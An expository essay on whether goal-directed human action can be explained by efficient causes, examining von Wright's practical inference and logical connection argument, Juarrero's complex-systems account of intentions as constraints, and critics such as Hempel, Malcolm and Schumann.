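# Can efficient causes explain goal-directed action? The arguments of von Wright and Juarrero, and the replies

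## What would it be to explain an action by efficient causes?

In the philosophy of action, an action is something a person does, as opposed to something that happens to her or in her body. The usual example is the difference between a wink and a blink. The two eyelid movements may look exactly alike on film, but the wink is a signal the person could have withheld, while the blink is a reflex. In *Of Human Freedom*, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1984) describes someone who screams at the sight of a bull. If he screams to call for help, he acts for a reason and could have kept quiet; if he screams from pure fright, the scream may not be an action at all. In *Dynamics in Action*, the philosopher Alicia Juarrero (2000) lists three ways for an arm to go up: its owner raises it, someone else lifts it, or a muscle goes into spasm.

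If a blink and a wink are the same movement, the difference between them must lie elsewhere, perhaps in what happened just before. Dust in the eye brings about a blink, and a wish to share a joke brings about a wink. This explains the action by its efficient cause, the traditional name for whatever brings a change about. Von Wright and Juarrero both think this kind of explanation, as modern philosophers usually understand it, fails, but they disagree about what should replace it.

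### One action, four causes

The term "efficient cause" goes back to Aristotle, who recognised four kinds of cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* presents them as answers to four questions: what something is made out of, what it is, where the change comes from, and what its good is. Suppose Anna opens a window to let fresh air into a stuffy room. The material cause is her arm and the window, though this kind of cause suits a bronze statue better than an action. The formal cause is what the action is, the airing of a room. The efficient cause is Anna, the source of the change. The final cause is fresh air, for the sake of which she moves. The formal and final causes nearly coincide here, since only Anna's purpose makes the movement an airing of the room and not a test of the hinges. Aristotle thought that they often coincide in nature as well.

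Aristotle's efficient causes include things that do not push anything. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists "the man who gives advice" among them, so a friend who suggested opening the window would qualify. Aristotle even considers the art of bronze-casting, rather than the artisan, the most accurate efficient cause of a statue.

Aristotle's final causes do not always need a mind. Front teeth grow sharp and molars grow broad, and this regularly suits the animal's way of eating. An opponent might reply that the growth has only material causes and that the benefit is luck, just as rain does not fall for the sake of the corn. Aristotle answers that luck does not explain a regularity. He concludes that the teeth grow as they do for the sake of biting and chewing, without supposing that anybody wanted them to. He is arguing that final causes explain something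 that would otherwise go unexplained, which does not prove that they exist.

Early modern science kept the efficient cause and dropped the final one. Von Wright places this change in the mechanistic world-view that grew out of the new astronomy and physics of the late Renaissance and Baroque, and he credits Descartes with giving the resulting problem about free action its modern form. A mechanist can trace Anna's opening of the window back through her arm, muscles and nerves, perhaps to a stimulus outside her body, but this chain of causes doesn't include fresh air as a goal.

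According to Juarrero, philosophers not only gave up purposes but also came to picture every efficient cause as a kind of collision, like a pool cue striking a ball. They kept Aristotle's principle that nothing moves or changes itself in the same respect. Together, these assumptions make an intention a separate item that comes before the action and sets it going. Collier, in a review with the same title as Juarrero's 1999 book, *Dynamics in Action*, describes the resulting view of causation as "a series of bumps and nudges". As history, this is rather broad, because Newton's theory of gravitation, the great success of the new physics, did not involve collisions.

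### Pushes, independence and laws

The example of gravitation matters because "the modern picture of causation" covers three claims, and someone can hold any one of them without the other two.

The claim that causes are pushes concerns what a cause is like: it transmits force, as the cue does. This is Juarrero's main target.

The claim that cause and effect are logically independent comes from David Hume. A spark may cause an explosion, but there is no contradiction in a spark that fizzles out. Being a bachelor, by contrast, guarantees being unmarried by definition, and nobody would call one the cause of the other. As the philosopher Panu Raatikainen points out in *Explanation and Understanding Revisited*, von Wright calls a causal relation "Humean" when it meets this requirement of independence. He does not thereby accept Hume's further view that causation is nothing more than regular succession,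 a point that *Causality and action* (1976) also makes. Von Wright's case depends on the independence claim. Dropping the idea that causes push their effects does not weaken that claim, because a cause that exerts no force could still be logically independent of its effect.

The claim that explaining means deducing from laws concerns explanation, and only indirectly the world. Its standard statement is by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. Philosophers call it the covering-law model, a name that Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, borrowed from William Dray, a philosopher of history and a critic of the model. In outline it looks like this:

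| Part of the explanation | Content |
|---|---|
| L₁, L₂, … Lᵣ | general laws |
| C₁, C₂, … Cₖ | particular conditions, before or at the time of the event |
| Therefore: E | a description of the event to be explained |

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. E must follow logically from the premises; the premises must include at least one law that the deduction needs; they must be testable by experiment or observation; and they must be true. An explanation of this kind could also have served as a prediction if someone had put the premises together before the event. The conditions C₁ to Cₖ jointly cause the event in the sense that the laws imply that an event of that kind follows whenever such conditions hold. The 1948 paper deals only with exceptionless laws. Hempel later added a statistical version, in which the premises make the event probable.

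### A falling stone and an open window

A stone dropped from 20 metres above the ground fits the model well. The law is Galileo's: a body that falls freely from rest near the earth's surface covers a distance s = ½gt² in time t, where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. The particular conditions are the height, the fact that the stone starts from rest, and the absence of obstacles or appreciable air resistance. Solving for t gives √(2 × 20 / 9.8), so the stone lands about two seconds after its release. A physicist can explain why Galileo's law holds by deriving it (to a good approximation) from Newton's laws and the mass and radius of the earth, and no part of the explanation mentions pushing.

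Now the window.

| Part of the explanation | The stone | The window |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Freely falling bodies cover ½gt² | Anyone who wants something, and believes that a certain act will secure it, does that act |
| Conditions | Released from rest at 20 m; nothing in the way | Anna wants fresh air; she believes that opening the window will let it in |
| Event | It lands after about two seconds | Anna opens the window |

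The deduction is valid. Hempel and Oppenheim did not think Anna's having a goal prevented a causal explanation. The goal lies in the future and may never come about (there may be smoke outside), so it cannot determine her behaviour now. But her desire and belief are present before she acts, so they can be included among the particular conditions, and then there is "no formal difference" between explaining by motives and explaining by causes. Hempel and Oppenheim also did not think it was a problem that we cannot observe motives directly. We cannot directly observe the electric charges on two metal spheres either, but we can test for them, and we can test for motives through what people say and do.

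The law is plainly false as it stands. Anna may want fresh air but leave the window shut because a baby is asleep beside it. So the law has to say that an agent does the act unless she has a stronger reason against it, something prevents her, or she changes her mind. Von Wright says that when an agent weighs reasons against each other, the way she then acts shows which were stronger. If that is the test, no behaviour could refute the amended law. He makes a similar point about decisions. Suppose that someone has decided to do something, is able to do it, has the opportunity and meets no obstacle, and that we attribute every failure to act to interference or a change of mind. Then it is logically necessary that she acts, and the supposed law about human beings is only a remark about what we mean by "decide" or "want".

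A defender of the model can instead measure the strength of Anna's wishes by asking her beforehand or by watching what she did on other days. This gives the law content again, but the exceptions also return. Having to choose between an empty law and one with exceptions seems to be the main difficulty in the second case. We face no such choice with the stone, because we can measure height and time without first knowing whether Galileo's law held.

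Hempel's own version of explanation by reasons adds the premise that the agent was rational, and appeals to a generalisation about what any rational agent in her situation "will probably do". *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) compares this with Dray's alternative, which replaces the generalisation with a judgement that, in such a situation, opening the window is "the thing to do". Dray has a point, since we normally want to know what made the action sensible from Anna's point of view. But people don't always do the sensible thing, so his premises do not entail that she opened the window. Hempel's premises do not strictly entail it either, since his generalisation covers only what a rational agent will probably do.

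Actions may still have causes even if their explanations don't fit the covering-law model. Hempel and Oppenheim give the example of a car that overturned because a tyre burst at high speed. Nobody who explains the accident this way can state the laws and conditions from which it follows, yet nobody doubts that the burst tyre was a cause. Hempel and Oppenheim regard such explanations as incomplete, and would say the same of the window example. Many philosophers now think the model fails even for natural science, and Raatikainen says that agreement on this is practically universal. If so, the fact that Anna's action doesn't fit the model is little evidence about whether her desire was a cause. Rejecting the model doesn't remove the separate suspicion that wanting and doing are connected by meaning.

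### Reasons as causes, and two dissenters

Causalism is the view that reasons and intentions explain actions by causing them. *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009) attributes one version to the followers of Hume, citing a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. In this version, an action is a bodily movement caused by a desire that things be a certain way, together with a belief that making the movement has a suitable chance of bringing this about. Movements with other causes merely happen to people. A wink, for example, is an eyelid movement caused in a suitable way by a wish to signal and a belief that winking will do it. A causalist need not think that the wish pushes the eyelid, or that anyone can state a law connecting the two.

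*Functional Explanations* (2014) describes the claim that every action must make sense in the light of the agent's beliefs and desires as part of a fairly standard picture. Causalism goes further. People often have reasons on which they do not act. In one of von Wright's examples, a man turns down a party, saying that he has another engagement. He does have one, but he is also shy and afraid of meeting a certain guest. All of these are reasons for declining, and we still want to know which of them he acted on. Causalists answer that he acted on the one that caused him to decline. Von Wright gives a different answer, which he admits readers may find shocking. He holds that the reasons that moved the man are those in the light of which we explain what he did, and that no further fact makes the explanation true.

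In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), von Wright argues that an intention, together with a belief about what it takes to carry it out, explains an action without causing it. Hume required a cause to be independent of its effect, and von Wright holds that intention and action are not independent because they are conceptually connected. This is known as the logical connection argument. On his view, natural science may go on explaining by covering laws, but the study of human action has its own pattern of explanation, which he calls practical inference. By 1984 he was willing to let people call reasons "causes", provided that the word does not obscure the conceptual difference between reasons for action and causes of events in nature.

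Juarrero published *Dynamics in Action* in 1999, condensed it into an article the following year, and returned to its themes in *Context Changes Everything* (2023). She draws on the theory of complex systems, whose parts interact to form an organised whole that in turn affects the parts. She argues that an intention causes an action by acting as a constraint, a condition that changes which behaviours are possible or probable, and that it goes on guiding the action until it is finished. In her example, once I intend to greet you, I become more likely to wave and less likely to turn away. She calls this kind of influence "causal—but not efficiently causal". She holds that, because such causes depend on history and context, we explain an action by telling in detail how it came about rather than by deducing it from laws.

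Juarrero's reason for giving up on laws is open to question. Hempel and Oppenheim had already considered the objection that human behaviour depends on a person's past. They replied that the magnetisation of iron and the fatigue of metal also depend on the past, and that physicists have found general regularities for both. A system whose behaviour depends on its history can therefore still follow laws, so Juarrero needs the further claim that complex systems can reorganise themselves in ways nobody could have predicted.

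Von Wright and Juarrero disagree about whether intentions are causes. Von Wright more or less accepts the modern concept of a cause and denies that intentions fall under it. Juarrero thinks the concept is too narrow, and that philosophers can count intentions as causes once they stop modelling every cause on a collision.

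## Why did von Wright deny that intentions cause actions?

If someone asks Anna why she is opening the window, she will probably mention something she wants and something she believes. Von Wright arranges answers of this kind as a short inference:

1. Anna intends to air the room.
2. Anna believes that she cannot air the room unless she opens the window.
3. Therefore, Anna opens the window.

This is a practical inference in its simplest form. Each line is about Anna, and none is a law about what people do when they want fresh air. Von Wright thought that the first two lines still lead to the third because of what it means to intend something. Raatikainen explains that von Wright also thought an intention could cause behaviour only if a general law connected the two, and that he denied that the inference contains or presupposes such a law.

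Von Wright later admitted that the name "practical inference" is misleading, since he did not claim that people go through these steps before they act. Anna may open the window while thinking about something else. According to Hatziioannou (1997), in *The Role of Causes in Action Explanations*, von Wright meant the practical inference as a standard for complete explanations of action, much as the covering-law model is a standard for explanations in natural science. We can read it from the bottom up to explain why Anna opened the window, or from the top down, before she has acted, to predict that she will.

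### Closing the gaps in the inference

As it stands, the inference is invalid, because both premises can be true while the window stays shut. Von Wright amended it until he thought it was as close to conclusive as possible. Maranhão (2006), in *Von Wright e o Silogismo Prático como Método de Compreensão da Ação*, explains the main amendments with a similar example, about a man who wants to cool a room. Suppose Anna wants fresh air in the room at 9 p.m., when her guests arrive, and thinks she must open the window by 8:30.

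| How the window may stay shut | Von Wright's amendment |
|---|---|
| She pushes, but the frame has swollen and the window will not move | The conclusion is only that she sets herself to open it |
| It is six o'clock, and she sees no need to do anything yet | The premises give a time for the goal and a latest time for the act |
| At seven it starts to snow, and she gives up the plan | She has the intention and the belief "from now on", until the time to act |
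| Her watch is slow, and at half past eight she thinks it is only eight | She acts no later than when she thinks the time has come |
| At half past eight she is deep in a novel | The conclusion does not hold if she forgets the time |
| She faints, or someone locks her out of the room | The conclusion does not hold if something prevents her |

With the amendments in place, the inference about Anna becomes:

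1. From now on, Anna intends to have fresh air in the room at nine.
2. From now on, she considers that she cannot achieve this unless she opens the window by half past eight.
3. Therefore, when she thinks that half past eight has come, if not before, she sets herself to open the window, unless she forgets the time or something prevents her.

Von Wright states the inference for any agent A, any goal p at a time t, and any act q that A considers necessary for p by some time t′. He does not add that Anna believes she can open the window. Hatziioannou points out that the premises already imply this, since she could hardly intend to air the room if she thought opening the window was the only way to do it and that she could not open it.

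The second premise treats opening the window as necessary. Critics, among them the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, objected that people often choose a means they think sufficient but not necessary. If the room has two windows and opening either would air it, the premises imply only that Anna sets herself to open one of them. Von Wright accepts this. If she chose the left window because it was nearer, she also intended to air the room with as little effort as possible, which required opening the left one. If nothing favoured the left window, he thinks we can explain why she opened a window but not why she opened that one. This seems right, since we don't expect people to have a reason for taking one of two identical tins from a shelf rather than the other.

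The clause about prevention is more troublesome, because if it covers anything that might keep Anna from trying, the inference can never fail and is as empty as a law about wanting that no behaviour could refute. Von Wright therefore needs to limit the clause to hindrances we can recognise without first knowing whether she tried, such as a locked door, paralysis or overwhelming fear.

### Melden's version of the argument

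Even a valid practical inference would not by itself show that Anna's intention is not a cause. Von Wright also needs Hume's requirement of independence, which other philosophers had already used against causalism. Schumann, in *Von Wright's theory of action and the "Logical Connection Argument"*, traces the logical connection argument to A. I. Melden, who pointed out that nobody can say which intention Anna has without mentioning what she intends to do. We can, however, describe a spark without mentioning any explosion. Melden inferred that an intention, unlike a spark, cannot be a cause.

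His observation about intentions is hard to dispute. Von Wright makes a similar one about the will in his 1984 lectures, where he says there is no such thing as "mere" willing, since to will is always to will something. But an order for a pizza also can't be identified without mentioning the pizza, yet the order can cause the restaurant to deliver one, and sometimes no pizza arrives.

The philosopher Frederick Stoutland made the objection in general terms. He called the connection Melden had found a "weak" logical connection. It links an intention with its content but leaves open whether the person will ever do what she intends. A "strong" connection would exist only if we could know, without looking, that whenever the intention occurs, the action occurs too. Von Wright agreed that the weak connection is compatible with intentions causing actions, so he had to find a stronger one.

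### The argument from verification

He looked for it in the way we find out about actions and intentions. Applied to Anna, his argument has seven steps:

1. To verify that Anna opened the window, as opposed to merely moving so that it opened, we must verify that she had an intention and a belief that would lead to that action.
2. To verify that she had the intention and the belief, we must look at her behaviour and understand it as action.
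3. So we cannot verify the premises of the practical inference independently of its conclusion, or the conclusion independently of the premises.
4. If two statements are logically independent, it must be possible in principle to verify or refute each without the other.
5. So the premises and the conclusion are not logically independent.
6. A Humean cause is logically independent of its effect.
7. Therefore, Anna's intention is not a Humean cause of her opening the window.

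Von Wright asks how we could establish that someone has an intention and that she acted. If his argument works, it connects Anna's having the intention with her acting. Melden's argument, which concerned only how we describe an intention, did not make that connection.

We usually see at once that someone is opening a window, which may seem to count against the first step. Von Wright agrees that in ordinary cases we say this without reflection. Hatziioannou suggests in his defence that we can do so only because we already have some idea of the purposes for which people open windows. Our reliance on purposes is easier to notice when the behaviour is strange. In an example of Stoutland's, we see a man making movements at a window and cannot tell whether he is doing anything intentionally. Once we notice that he has a glass cutter, it makes sense to suppose that he intends to get into the house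 and believes he has to cut a hole in the glass, and we begin to see his movements as cutting a hole.

In the second step, von Wright considers the other evidence we might have. We could look at Anna's habits and find that she airs the room before every party. But to know that she aired it on those occasions, and did not just knock the window open with her elbow, we had to understand her earlier behaviour as intentional. We could ask her, but her answer is another action, and she may be lying or may have misunderstood the question. We could also look for actions that conflict with the supposed intention. Someone who intends to go to the theatre tomorrow evening will not knowingly book a cinema seat for the same hour. Here too we have to establish that the person booked the seat on purpose and knew the times.

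Each piece of evidence therefore leads to further practical inferences. Von Wright regards this as a fact about the concept of intention, which better instruments would not change. A neuroscientist looking for the brain state that goes with an intention to open a window would first have to identify people with that intention from what they said and did.

### Is there other evidence for an intention?

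In 1974 a critic in the journal *Inquiry* objected that von Wright had blurred the difference between acting intentionally and acting with an intention. A man who hums while he washes the dishes may be humming intentionally, since he notices it and could stop, but without any purpose. If so, we can establish that he is humming intentionally without finding the premises of a practical inference. The critic also distinguished an intention to perform an action, such as opening the window, from an intention to bring about a consequence of it, such as fresh air. The practical inference starts from the intention to bring about the consequence, but we seem to need only Anna's intention to open the window to know that she opened it on purpose.

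Von Wright held that people do many things intentionally that they did not, strictly speaking, intend to do. In Hatziioannou's example, I fill the kettle intentionally, but I intend to make coffee. The best reply on von Wright's behalf is probably to limit the first step of his argument to actions with a further purpose, since a practical inference could not explain any others. That step would then cover filling the kettle but not humming, which has no further purpose.

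Even with this limit, the first step is weaker than von Wright needs. Hatziioannou describes a man who opens a door. We can verify that he did so intentionally by establishing either that he meant to let one person out or that he meant to let another person in. We have to find some intention, but not necessarily the one the explanation mentions. The critic in *Inquiry* also accused von Wright of conflating the verification of intentions in general with the verification of a specific one.

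The second step has a similar weakness. Suppose that at six o'clock Anna said she would air the room later. Von Wright can reply that we have to understand her remark as an action, and as a sincere one. But it is a different action from opening the window, and we can understand it before she has opened anything. His reply shows that we cannot find out about people's intentions without understanding some of their actions. Hume's requirement, however, concerns a particular cause and its particular effect, and the reply doesn't show that we have to understand Anna's opening the window to find out about her intention to air the room.

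Von Wright could insist that only what Anna does at half past eight, and no earlier evidence, can settle what she intended. The philosophers Rex Martin and Raimo Tuomela objected that this would be circular, because the only reason to treat the action as decisive would be that a person with the intention is logically bound to act, which is what he set out to prove.

The fourth step, which moves from what we can verify to what is logically independent, is also open to some doubt. Tuomela observed that two statements in a scientific theory may be independent even though nobody can verify them separately. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that problems about verification cannot rule out that intentions and actions exist independently of each other. Von Wright would answer that an intention is not a separate state or event behind the behaviour. He suggests, with some hesitation,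 that "the behaviour's intentionality is its place in a story about the agent". If that is right, the intention is not a separate thing that could cause the behaviour. But causalists believe that it is, so he cannot simply assume otherwise when arguing against them, as Hatziioannou concedes.

### The assassin who does not shoot

Von Wright himself asked whether someone could have the intention and the belief, remember them, face no hindrance, and still do nothing. Hatziioannou explains why his argument depends on the answer. To show that two statements are logically dependent, von Wright has to find at least one combination of truth and falsity that is contradictory. There is no contradiction in Anna intending to air the room and opening the window, in her doing neither, or in her opening it for some other reason. The only combination left is that she intends to air the room and, although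 all the conditions hold, does not even try.

Von Wright tests this combination with a more dramatic example. A man has resolved to kill a tyrant and believes that he has to shoot him. He gets near enough and takes aim, but when the time comes, he does not shoot. He has not forgotten his plan or changed his mind. Doctors find no paralysis, and there is no sign that fear stopped him. Nor is he holding back. People hold back on purpose, so if he were doing that, we could ask what his purpose was and construct another practical inference.

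One could respond that the man never really intended to kill the tyrant. Von Wright saw that anyone who says this is using the validity of the practical inference as a standard for interpreting the case, and so cannot also use the case to test that validity. He chose not to respond this way, and concluded that if we can imagine such a case, the action does not follow from the premises with logical necessity, and "to insist that it does would be dogmatism".

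Von Wright did not give up the logical connection entirely. He said the inference is conclusive once the action has begun and we are looking for premises to explain it. His reason is that we can verify an intention only by starting from some behaviour and asking how to understand it, and the assassin's case includes no behaviour to start from. If the man had fired, we could understand the movement of his finger as an attempt to kill the tyrant only by ascribing a suitable intention and belief to him. Likewise, the inference is conclusive for Anna only when she has set herself to open the window and we see this as something she is doing on purpose. Von Wright calls this necessity *ex post actu*, or after the act.

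Before Anna acts, von Wright allows only the weaker conclusion that she must open the window. This follows from her intention to get fresh air and the fact that she will not get it unless she opens the window. As Maranhão notes, this inference raises no problem, since "must" here means only that she wants something she will not get otherwise. But it does not settle whether she will open the window.

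### Does the concession undo the argument?

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher, criticized von Wright's idea of necessity after the act in an essay for *Georg Henrik Von Wright*, the Library of Living Philosophers' collection on von Wright's work. If the premises now include the fact that Anna opened the window, the conclusion that she opened it follows trivially. If they don't include that fact, they are the same premises as before, and they entail no more at nine o'clock than they did at six. Martin made the same criticism. Von Wright eventually agreed that the idea "is obscure".

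The concession therefore seriously weakens von Wright's argument. If a person can have the intention and the opportunity and still not try, none of the four combinations is contradictory, and Anna's intention meets Hume's requirement after all. The fact that she has now acted does not change this. After a barrel of gunpowder explodes, we are certain that it exploded, but we do not infer that the spark was not the cause.

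Schumann thinks that von Wright should never have conceded the point, because the idle assassin is impossible. An agent has the opportunity to act when the time has come and he has the necessary skills, remembers his plan and faces no physical or psychological hindrance. If he then does nothing, we take back the claim that he intended to act. Schumann regards this as a truth about the word "intention", not as dogmatism. He adds that people who express an intention commit themselves to acting on it when they can, and are insincere if they don't.

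It is doubtful that usage is this definite. If the assassin had planned the murder for a year, bought the gun and talked his way into the palace, many people would say that he did intend to shoot and that something must have stopped him, even after the doctors had found nothing. That saves the inference only by counting whatever stopped him as a hindrance, and then no case could refute it. The point about sincerity is not decisive either, because people sincerely announce plans and later fail to act on them. Even if Schumann were right about the meaning of the word, causalists could still give Davidson's reply that conceptual connections hold between descriptions of events and leave open whether one event caused the other.

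Von Wright later took a more modest position. He described the connection as partly a condition for finding an action intelligible and partly a condition for applying the concept of intention. Malcolm, who called the connection "semi-entailment", had explained the second part by arguing that we could not say someone had intentions unless his inexplicable failures to act were extremely rare. This is plausible, because if someone kept announcing plans but never acted on them, although nothing prevented her, we would have little reason to call them intentions. But Malcolm's claim is about what happens over many cases, and such claims are compatible with causation. Similarly, a substance counts as a poison only if it tends to harm people who take enough of it, but a poison can still cause a particular death.

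Maranhão develops the point about intelligibility by turning the practical inference into a deduction about understanding. If we understand Anna as wanting fresh air and believing that she has to open the window to get it, then we can understand what she did as intentionally opening the window. To make this strictly valid, he adds the premise that behaviour is intelligible as intentional if we take the agent to see it as a means to her purpose. The deduction no longer shows that she acted, only how we can make sense of her behaviour once we have observed it.

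It also makes sense of too much. In Maranhão's example, a woman covers herself with mud, and an observer explains that she intends to visit Venus and thinks this is the only way to get there. The purpose and the means fit together, but few people would feel they now understood her. Von Wright replied to such difficulties that some explanations let us understand an action better than others because they fit more of what we know about the agent, her community and her situation. That is a sensible way to choose between explanations, but the one we choose won't follow from the evidence, only fit it better than its rivals do.

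Hatziioannou draws a limited conclusion in von Wright's favour. He thinks the argument does not prove that intentions cannot be causes, but does suggest that calling them causes adds nothing to our explanations of actions. We expect Anna to open the window because we know what it is to intend something, and we need no law for that. He quotes a similar later remark by von Wright, that when we predict someone will act on an intention, we are really predicting that she will not change her mind. *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding* (1990) concludes the opposite, that the practical inference is itself a causal principle and has the character of a law.

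The assassin example also counts against von Wright here. The assassin does not shoot, even though he has not changed his mind. If that is possible, then someone who predicts that Anna will open the window is predicting both that she will keep her intention and that she will act on it, as most people do when they can. The second prediction does not follow from the meaning of "intention", so it must rest on experience of how people behave. A causalist will say that this is experience of what intentions cause.

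## What can causal explanation cover, according to von Wright?

Whether this is really experience of causes depends on what a cause is. A cause must be more than logically independent of its effect, since the number of chairs in Anna's room is logically independent of the weather but does not cause it. Von Wright gives a fuller account in the 1971 definition that Raatikainen quotes, where p is a cause of q if and only if we could bring about q by doing p, or could remove or prevent q by suppressing p. On this account, opening a window on a cold evening causes the room to cool because a person could cool the room by opening the window.

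The definition separates causes from things that merely accompany an effect. A barometer regularly falls before a storm, but nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle down. Falling air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. If causation were only regular succession, as Hume's followers held, it would be hard to explain why the barometer does not cause the storm.

Before von Wright, the British philosophers R. G. Collingwood and Douglas Gasking had linked causes to what people can produce. According to Popa's *Causality, Human Action, and Experimentation*, von Wright was the first of the three to connect this idea with scientific experiments. Gasking, by contrast, thought scientists hardly ever use the notion of a cause.

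### How an experimenter learns what causes what

Von Wright works with a simplified world made up of independent states of affairs, each of which either holds or does not hold at a given moment. With n such states, there are 2ⁿ ways for the world to be at that moment. If we consider only whether Anna's window is open, whether her heating is on and whether her room is warm, there are 2³ = 8 ways for the world to be. Over three successive moments, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 conceivable histories. Von Wright draws the possible histories as a tree that branches wherever more than one state could come next. The actual history is a single path through the tree.

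A system, in his sense, is a fragment of this tree, with an initial state, some possible later stages and an end. It is closed if nothing outside it causes what happens at those stages. Suppose the heating is off, and Anna does not know whether an open window will cool the room by half past seven. The possibilities are:

```
7:00                 7:10                 7:30

shut, warm  -------- shut, warm  -------- shut, warm
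    |
    |  Anna opens the window
    v
open, warm  ---+---- open, cooler ------- open, cool
               |
               +---- open, warm  -------- open, warm
```

The experiment begins in the state at the top left, which von Wright calls α. Anna is confident from experience that the window will stay shut unless somebody opens it. She opens it, which changes α into a, the initial state of the system, and then watches without interfering. Suppose the room cools.

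An earlier event might have caused both the window's opening and the room's cooling, just as falling pressure causes both the barometer reading and the storm. Von Wright argues that Anna can rule this out. An earlier event could have been sufficient for the window to open only if an unbroken chain of sufficient conditions led from it through α. But α would not have changed into a without Anna's intervention, so neither α nor anything before it was sufficient for a.

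She also needs to know what happens if she leaves the window shut. If the room stays warm on similar evenings when she does, she can conclude that the room cools because she opens the window and not because it is getting late. Popa compares this with a drug trial, in which researchers give the drug to one group of patients and compare them with an otherwise similar group who do not receive it.

This is a good description of what experiments are for, and von Wright has some reason to say that in them "the notions of action and of causation meet". But one trial would not be enough, since a cold wind might have started just as Anna opened the window. Her confidence that the window would otherwise have stayed shut is also causal knowledge, drawn from earlier experience. Experimenters therefore need some causal knowledge before they can add to it.

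### An action's result and its consequences

If opening a window means causing it to open, the words "by doing p" make von Wright's explanation of causing circular. He replies by distinguishing an action's result from its consequences. The result is the change that must happen for the action to have taken place. If the window stays shut, Anna has not opened it. The consequences are further changes that the result causes, such as the cooling of the room.

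The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory* quotes von Wright's view that the link between an action and its result is "intrinsic, logical and not causal". If so, when Anna opens a window and the room cools, her action causes the room to cool but does not cause the window to open, and his agency account of causation is not circular. Von Wright accepts that the concept of action must then be as basic as the concept of a cause.

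How we describe an action determines which change is its result. If we say that Anna aired the room, the fresh air is the result, and the opening of the window is one of the steps that led to it. The result may also be that something stays as it was. Von Wright's example in his 1984 lectures is pressing a hand against a door to stop someone else from pushing it open.

The distinction is useful, but it does not fully answer the worry. Anna has not killed a plant unless the plant is dead. This connection is as logical as the one between opening a window and the window's being open. Yet killing a plant means causing its death, for example by overwatering it. An action can therefore be logically connected with its result and still include a causal process that leads to that result. Von Wright himself says that when he opens a lock, the movements of his hands cause it to open.

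Von Wright could reply that the simplest actions are different, because Anna doesn't usually raise her arm by first making some other movement. But causalists think that raising an arm consists in the arm going up because of an intention. If they are right, even the simplest actions include a causal process, and von Wright's account of causation is circular. So he cannot use it against causalists without first showing that they are wrong about action.

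### Volcanoes and galaxies

The other common objection is that the definition puts human beings at the centre of nature. The eruption of Vesuvius destroyed Pompeii, but nobody can make a volcano erupt. In 1971 von Wright replied that an eruption and the destruction of a city are both complex events that we can divide into smaller ones. For example, a heavy stone that falls on someone's head kills him, and a roof collapses under too much weight. People can drop stones and load roofs, so we know these connections from experience.

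The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this will not work for distant galaxies that attract each other. If we say that their attraction is similar to the fall of a stone, we need to say in what respect. The natural answer is that the same law of gravitation governs both, and that has nothing to do with human action.

Popa thinks this objection overlooks a better answer, which von Wright also sketched in 1971. Even when we cannot produce p, we can suppose that if we were able to produce it, we could thereby bring about q. He developed this answer in *Causality and Determinism* (1974), where he says that such a statement is true or false whether or not anyone ever becomes able to produce p. Causation, he now says, is "ontically independent of agency", meaning that causes would exist even if nobody could act. But our concept of a cause does depend on action, since we would not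 understand what causal dependence means if we could not interfere with things.

This removes the absurd implication that there were no causes before there were people, but it also makes the account less ambitious. If moving one galaxy would change the path of another, that is presumably because of their masses and the distance between them. Those facts then explain the attraction, and the reference to action explains only how we came to have the idea of causation. The philosopher James Woodward has since developed a version of the theory in which a suitable change need not be anybody's action.

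### Nerve events and the arm that rises

When Anna reaches for a book on a high shelf, her arm goes up. If events in her nerves and brain are sufficient for the movement, as a mechanist would say, they seem to leave nothing for Anna to do. It also looks like a remarkable coincidence that physical causes raise her arm just when she has a reason to raise it. Von Wright calls this the problem of congruence, a name he takes from Stoutland, and devotes most of his second 1984 lecture to it.

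Von Wright argues that the two explanations explain different things. The nerve events explain why Anna's arm rose, and her wish for the book explains why she reached for it. We could describe somebody's movements in complete detail without knowing what he was doing. A man who turns a key in a cupboard door may be unlocking the cupboard, testing whether he can manage a difficult lock, or checking which key fits. Von Wright thinks philosophers have overlooked this because their favourite example is someone who raises an arm for no further purpose, where describing the movement hardly differs from describing the action.

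This does not yet explain the coincidence. For that, von Wright turns to how people learn. Suppose Anna hears an order and obeys it. Sound waves reach her ear and change the activity in her brain, which then sends impulses to her muscles. The sounds have this effect only because she once learned the language and learned what orders are, and learning these things changed her nervous system. The changes that let her understand the order also let her muscles respond to it. He matches the two descriptions roughly as follows:

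| What we say about Anna | What happens in her body |
|---|---|
| She understands that an order is a reason to act | Learning has prepared her nervous system to respond in certain ways |
| She now has such a reason | Sound waves stimulate the prepared nervous system |
| She sets herself to act | Nerve impulses go to her muscles |
| She carries out the order | Her muscles contract and her limbs move |

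Von Wright holds that an action and the bodily movement involved in it form only one chain of events in space and time. No extra event turns the movement of an arm into an action.

Even so, von Wright refuses to identify Anna's reasons with states of her brain. He regards the brain state as a symptom of the reason, as a rash is a symptom of measles, because we can match the two only after recognising the reason from what people say and do. He adds that having a reason is a "global" fact about a person, without a definite place or time. We may have to know much about Anna's past, and about what she does later, before we can say that she had a particular reason.

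### The secret injection

To test whether the two explanations can conflict, von Wright imagines that someone secretly gives a man an injection that is bound to make his arm rise at a certain moment. At that moment, the man reaches for a book. If his arm had gone up a second earlier, he would have been surprised that it moved by itself. But he notices nothing unusual, and when we ask him why he raised his arm, he says he wanted the book. Von Wright concludes that he acted freely, because he acted for a reason. The person who gave the injection manipulated his body but not his action. To manipulate his action, she would have had to influence his reasons.

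This is hard to accept, because the man's arm would have gone up even if he had decided, half a second earlier, to leave the book where it was. It is more natural to say that he meant to raise his arm but the injection raised it. Von Wright's own account of experiments supports this. Anna learned something by opening the window only because it would have stayed shut if she had left it alone. The man's arm would not have stayed down if he had done nothing, so by the same standard he did not bring about its rising.

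In ordinary cases, however, the two explanations do seem compatible. If Anna had not wanted the book, different events would have taken place in her brain, and her arm would have stayed by her side. The nerve events are sufficient for the movement, but they are not independent of what she wants.

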